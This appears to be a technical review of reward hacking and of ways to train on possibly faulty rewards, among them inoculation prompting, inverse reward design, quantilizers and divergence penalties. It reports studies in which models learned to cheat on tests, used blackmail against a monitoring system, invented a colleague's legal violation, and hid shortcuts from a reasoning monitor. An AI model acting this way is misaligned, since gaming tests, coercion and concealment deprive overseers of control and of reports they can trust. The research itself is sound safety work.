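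Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on the 103 impossible single-function tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. The instructions hinted at the available cheats, such as ending the program before any test ran. After 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat were cheating almost every time.

The researchers then tested for misbehaviour in three ways. An AI auditor talked to each model to provoke bad behaviour. In a second test, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for monitoring it. In a third, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by inventing a legal violation by a human colleague. Misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

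The experiment is small and uses invented scenarios, with another AI model as the judge, so it can't show how often such misbehaviour would occur in ordinary use. But even a little cheating in training may matter. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) first trained models to imitate worked solutions. When as few as 1 per cent of these were cheats, the models learned to cheat, and later reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour and spread it to other kinds of task.

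### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid's team found that learning to cheat mostly did not lead to other misbehaviour if the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny got the same result with an instruction that called reward hacking aligned behaviour in this case. Their models still learned to cheat, but scored about the same for other misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat.

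The tests and rewards were the same with and without permission, but cheating meant disobeying the developers only when they hadn't permitted it. This supports Turner's claim that reward strengthens whatever led to an action, so the reward function alone doesn't determine what an agent learns.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, then trained it on the faulty tests without a permissive instruction. The model's answers favoured reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its training runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

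This is a reason for caution about Højmark and colleagues' method, which relies on similar documents, because a model can state a belief that doesn't shape its later behaviour as expected. However, Jose and Stastny found that documents worked when they created a new association instead of overriding an old one. A grader's preference in quotation marks is new to any model, so the results about quotation marks seem more reliable than those about honesty, a subject for which models already have strong associations.

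How well permission works in general is less certain. Jose and Stastny mention that Golechha and colleagues also tried to repeat the Anthropic study and found no measurable benefit. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which permission gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, but also notes that Anthropic has reported using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

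Researchers also disagree about why inoculation prompting works. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Riché and Warncke attribute part of the effect to using any fixed instruction in training, because a model may tie what it learns to that instruction and behave differently without it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the instruction's content matters too. It describes training a small Qwen model only on solutions that cheated. With two of the four permissive instructions tested, the model later solved more problems correctly than before training. Four unrelated instructions worked much worse.

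If a model ties its misbehaviour to the training instructions, the misbehaviour may return when the model sees something similar. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found this with permission and with two other remedies, mixing in harmless examples and training on good behaviour afterwards. The models behaved well in standard tests, but certain cues brought back the same broad misbehaviour as in untreated models. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes a related finding that a sentence worded like the permission can set off misbehaviour even if it means the opposite. A developer testing such a model would need to guess the right cues, which *Conditional misalignment* reports can be hard to predict.

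## Training on a reward that may be wrong

Giving a model permission to cheat can limit what else it learns from a faulty reward, but doesn't fix the reward. A designer who suspects a fault but can't find it still has to train the agent on some reward. The designer can have the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, limit how far training optimises the reward, or keep correcting the reward as failures appear.

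### The reward as evidence

People usually write a reward with certain situations in mind and check that it works in those situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Its designer expects only grass and dirt, so the reward has no sensible value for lava, and a robot that optimises it literally may drive into lava.

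Their method instead works out which true rewards could have led a reasonably competent designer to write this reward for the training maps. It assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if the resulting behaviour does well by the true reward on those maps. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain on a route. Let $w$ be a possible set of true weights, and let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average features of the routes that the proxy produces on the training maps. Then

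$$P(w \mid \text{proxy, training maps}) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before seeing the proxy, and $\beta$ is higher for a designer who is better at choosing rewards. $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, so weights that give every route a high reward do not become more probable for that reason.

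For example, suppose that on the training map a robot can reach the target over six squares of dirt, or over two of dirt and two of grass. The designer writes −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, and leaves lava at 0. The dirt route is worth −6 and the mixed route −8, so the robot takes the dirt route. For simplicity, let $\beta = 1$ and suppose that the only other possible proxy would have led to the mixed route. If grass really is worth −3, the probability that the designer would choose this proxy is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-8}) \approx 0.88$. If grass is really worth −1, the same as dirt, the mixed route is worth −4 and the probability is $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-4}) \approx 0.12$. The proxy is therefore good evidence that the designer dislikes grass. But it is no evidence of what lava is worth, because neither route contains lava and its value doesn't affect these probabilities.

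On a new map, the robot can cross two squares of dirt and two of lava, or go around over eight squares of dirt:

| True value of lava | Through the lava | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38 | −8 |
| 0 | −2 | −8 |
| −20 | −42 | −8 |

If the three values are equally likely, the route through the lava is worth −2 on average, and a robot that maximises the average will take it. Hadfield-Menell's team therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which goes around. (A worst case needs a fixed point of comparison, because adding a constant to every route under one candidate reward can change which candidate is worst. Comparing with typical behaviour on the training maps worked best.)

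In simulated grids, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. This held even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target. In another version, two sensors had always agreed in training, but one of them now identified lava as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

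The robot is cautious about anything new, so it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The candidate rewards have to include something close to the true one, and the method has to solve a planning problem for each proxy it considers. The method also uses a simple model of designers' mistakes that leaves out systematic biases.

More evidence from the designer can reduce uncertainty about the true reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines these rewards as evidence, which makes the designers' work easier. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to compare rewards, and choose the comparisons that should reveal most about the true one. Their method did substantially better than the original method in new environments.

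Disagreement is another possible sign that a reward is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when several value estimates differ or when annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking. The annotators were simulated. The method also assumes that large errors come with large disagreement, so it would not have helped with the hovering robot hand if the same illusion had fooled all the judges.

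### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

A designer who does not know where a reward fails may still trust some ordinary way of behaving. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which takes a trusted distribution of actions, ranks the actions by expected proxy reward, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the proposal, suggests weighting the actions by how likely a person is to take them.

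If the trusted distribution gives an action the probability $D(a)$, the quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ is at most $D(a)/q$. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be a cost that the proxy ignores. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]}{q}$$

An agent that picks from the top 10 per cent of the trusted distribution has at most ten times that distribution's expected cost. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same limit on cost does better.

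The earlier example with one disastrous policy in a million illustrates the bound. Half of the policies had proxy and true returns of 1, nearly all the others had returns of 0, and the disastrous one had a proxy return of 3 and a true return of −1,000.

| Policies kept | Chance of the disastrous policy | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.50 |
| Top 10 per cent | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 |
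| Top 0.1 per cent | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00 |
| Top 0.01 per cent | 1 in 100 | −9.0 |
| Only the best | Certain | −1,000 |

In that example, limiting the optimisation with a Kullback–Leibler penalty did not raise the average true return above 0.8 at any setting. The penalty lets a policy's probability grow exponentially with its proxy return, whereas a quantilizer multiplies that probability by at most $1/q$.

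The limit weakens over many decisions because the factors for each decision multiply. If an agent picks from the top 10 per cent five times in a row, a harmful sequence of actions can become 100,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on the kind of error. Suppose that nine out of ten human demonstrations bring a benefit of 100 that the proxy ignores, and the tenth does 900 of harm that it also ignores. An agent that imitates all the demonstrations loses nothing on average. But if the harmful demonstrations have the highest proxy reward, an agent that picks from the top 10 per cent loses 900 every time. If the ignored benefits can be arbitrarily large, so can this loss.

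Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three tasks by training networks to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers had higher true rewards than ordinary agents in all three tasks. But they did somewhat worse than networks that imitated every demonstration in two of the tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. In the hopping task, imitating the top 1 per cent of demonstrations was substantially better than imitating all of them.

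### Penalising departures from a trusted policy

Developers of language models more often use a penalty, which also limits optimisation but doesn't require choosing a moment to stop training early. They train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

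where $\pi_0$ is the trusted policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty compares the two policies' choices in each state. It takes no account of where those choices lead.

Small differences between policies at each step can add up to a large difference in outcome over a long task. Suppose that a trusted policy raises or lowers a patient's blood sugar by one unit at each step with equal probability, and a new policy raises it 55 per cent of the time and lowers it otherwise. The divergence between their choices is only 0.005 per step. After 1,000 steps, the trusted policy is within about 62 units of its starting point 95 per cent of the time, while the new policy is on average 100 units above it.

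Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observed this kind of drift in the insulin simulator that Pan and colleagues had used, this time with a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the trusted one led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise differences in visit counts. Let $\mu_{\pi}(s,a)$ be the visit count of a state-action pair, scaled so that all the counts add up to 1. The chi-squared divergence between the new and trusted policies is

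$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_{\pi}(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1$$

The chi-squared divergence rises steeply when the new policy seeks out situations that the trusted policy rarely visits. If a policy increases its time in some situation from 1 to 10 per cent, the chi-squared divergence is about 0.8 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.14. If the increase is instead from 0.01 to 10 per cent, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only 0.6. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, a policy could raise its average proxy score by about 10 with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0003, but its chi-squared divergence would be about 100 million.

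Laidlaw and colleagues derive the penalty from an assumption about why designers choose a proxy, namely that it correlates with the true reward in ordinary situations. Let $r$ be this correlation over the situations that the trusted policy visits, and scale both rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 there. If the new policy never enters a situation that the trusted policy never visits, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

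where both gains are increases in average reward per step over the trusted policy. With $r = 0.6$, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1.25, the true gain is at least 0.18. When the right side is negative, the bound guarantees no improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five tasks, using a second network to estimate how much the visit counts had changed. These are the median true returns over five runs at the best penalty strength:

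| Task | Proxy alone | Trusted policy | Kullback–Leibler penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
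| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the trusted one. The penalty on visits had the clearest advantage in the blood sugar and tomato tasks. In the chatbot task, a whole answer counts as a single action, so penalties on actions and visits are equivalent. The small difference in the chatbot row comes from the choice of divergence. The researchers chose the penalty strengths using the true reward, which a designer normally can't see.

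### Training against the worst plausible reward

The proxy is only one of many rewards with the assumed correlation to the true one. In April 2026, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, proposed training against whichever reward with that correlation is worst for the current policy. A formula gives this worst case directly. If $g$ is the proxy gain in standard deviations, then

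$$\text{worst-case true gain} = r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

Any policy with a proxy gain of $g$ has a divergence of at least $g^2$, so the method penalises only the divergence above $g^2$. When $r = 0.6$, a policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1.25 has a worst-case gain of 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, slightly above the 0.18 from the previous bound. A policy with a proxy gain of 2 and a divergence of 13 has a worst-case gain of 1.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.2. The method therefore ranks the first policy higher, although its proxy gain is half as large.

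Liu and colleagues compared this with their own runs of the chi-squared method:

| Task | True return, trusted policy | True return, chi-squared penalty | True return, worst-case training | Worst case, chi-squared penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
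| Tomato watering | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations of reward, not the units of the task. They leave out situations that the trusted policy never visits, where the worst case has no limit. Worst-case training lost some true return in three tasks and gained some in two. It greatly improved the worst case in most tasks, but every trained policy still scored below 0, the score the trusted policy would get, so keeping the trusted policy would have been better under at least one reward in the set.

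A designer who knows more about the true reward can narrow the set of possible rewards. In a second version, the true reward had to be a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. The worst-case gain rose to 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the epidemic. But the proxies left out commuting time and political cost, and when the worst-case reward could also include these features, the gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

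Choosing $r$ is also difficult. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 in traffic to 0.9 in the blood sugar task. Training on blood sugar with $r = 0.1$ gave a true return of about −169,000, far below the trusted policy's −79,700. A designer could estimate $r$ properly if they had the true reward for a sample of ordinary situations. More thorough training of the network that estimates visits also raised the training time in the blood sugar task from about 7 to 37 hours.

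### Correcting the reward as failures appear

The methods for limiting optimisation all keep the proxy fixed, but in practice designers often watch the agent and revise the reward when something goes wrong. Revising the reward requires less theory, but somebody has to notice each failure, ideally before it does any harm. With learned rewards, people also have to supply new comparisons in every round, and each round helps less than the last.

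Mindermann and colleagues point out that revising a reward by trial and error guarantees good behaviour only in the training environment. Each correction removes an error in the reward for states the agent has already visited. Retraining then changes how often the agent visits each state, and may lead it to another error that nobody has seen.

A correction can make matters worse if it penalises a visible sign of bad behaviour. Suppose honest work earns 0.4 on average, a shortcut earns 1, and the designer subtracts 0.8 whenever the agent mentions taking one. An admitted shortcut now earns 0.2, less than honest work, but an unmentioned one still earns 1. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described accidentally applying a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while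 the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

### What the methods need and what they give up

| Method | What the designer needs beforehand | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | The training situations, and candidate rewards that include something close to the true one | Opportunities that look unfamiliar |
| Quantilizer | A trusted distribution in which costly actions are rare | Actions much better than the trusted ones |
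| Chi-squared penalty | A trusted policy, and a suitable penalty strength | Improvements that require unfamiliar situations |
| Worst-case training | A trusted policy, and an estimate of the correlation | Some true return if the proxy was fairly good, and computing time |
| Repeated correction | People who can recognise each failure in time | Their time, and any harm done before they notice |

The loss in performance depends heavily on the task. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, training on the true reward showed how much improvement over the trusted policy was possible. Training with the chi-squared penalty achieved about 84 per cent of that improvement in the traffic task and 86 per cent in the blood sugar task, but only 11 per cent in the epidemic task. This is probably because a good epidemic policy has to behave very differently from the trusted one, and the penalty discourages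 such differences.

Several of these methods would be easier to use with a modest sample of behaviour scored by the true reward. The sample could help a designer estimate the correlation, set a penalty or decide when to stop. But a sample from the trusted policy contains few of the unfamiliar situations where the proxy is most likely to fail, so the designer also needs scores for the newly trained agent's behaviour.
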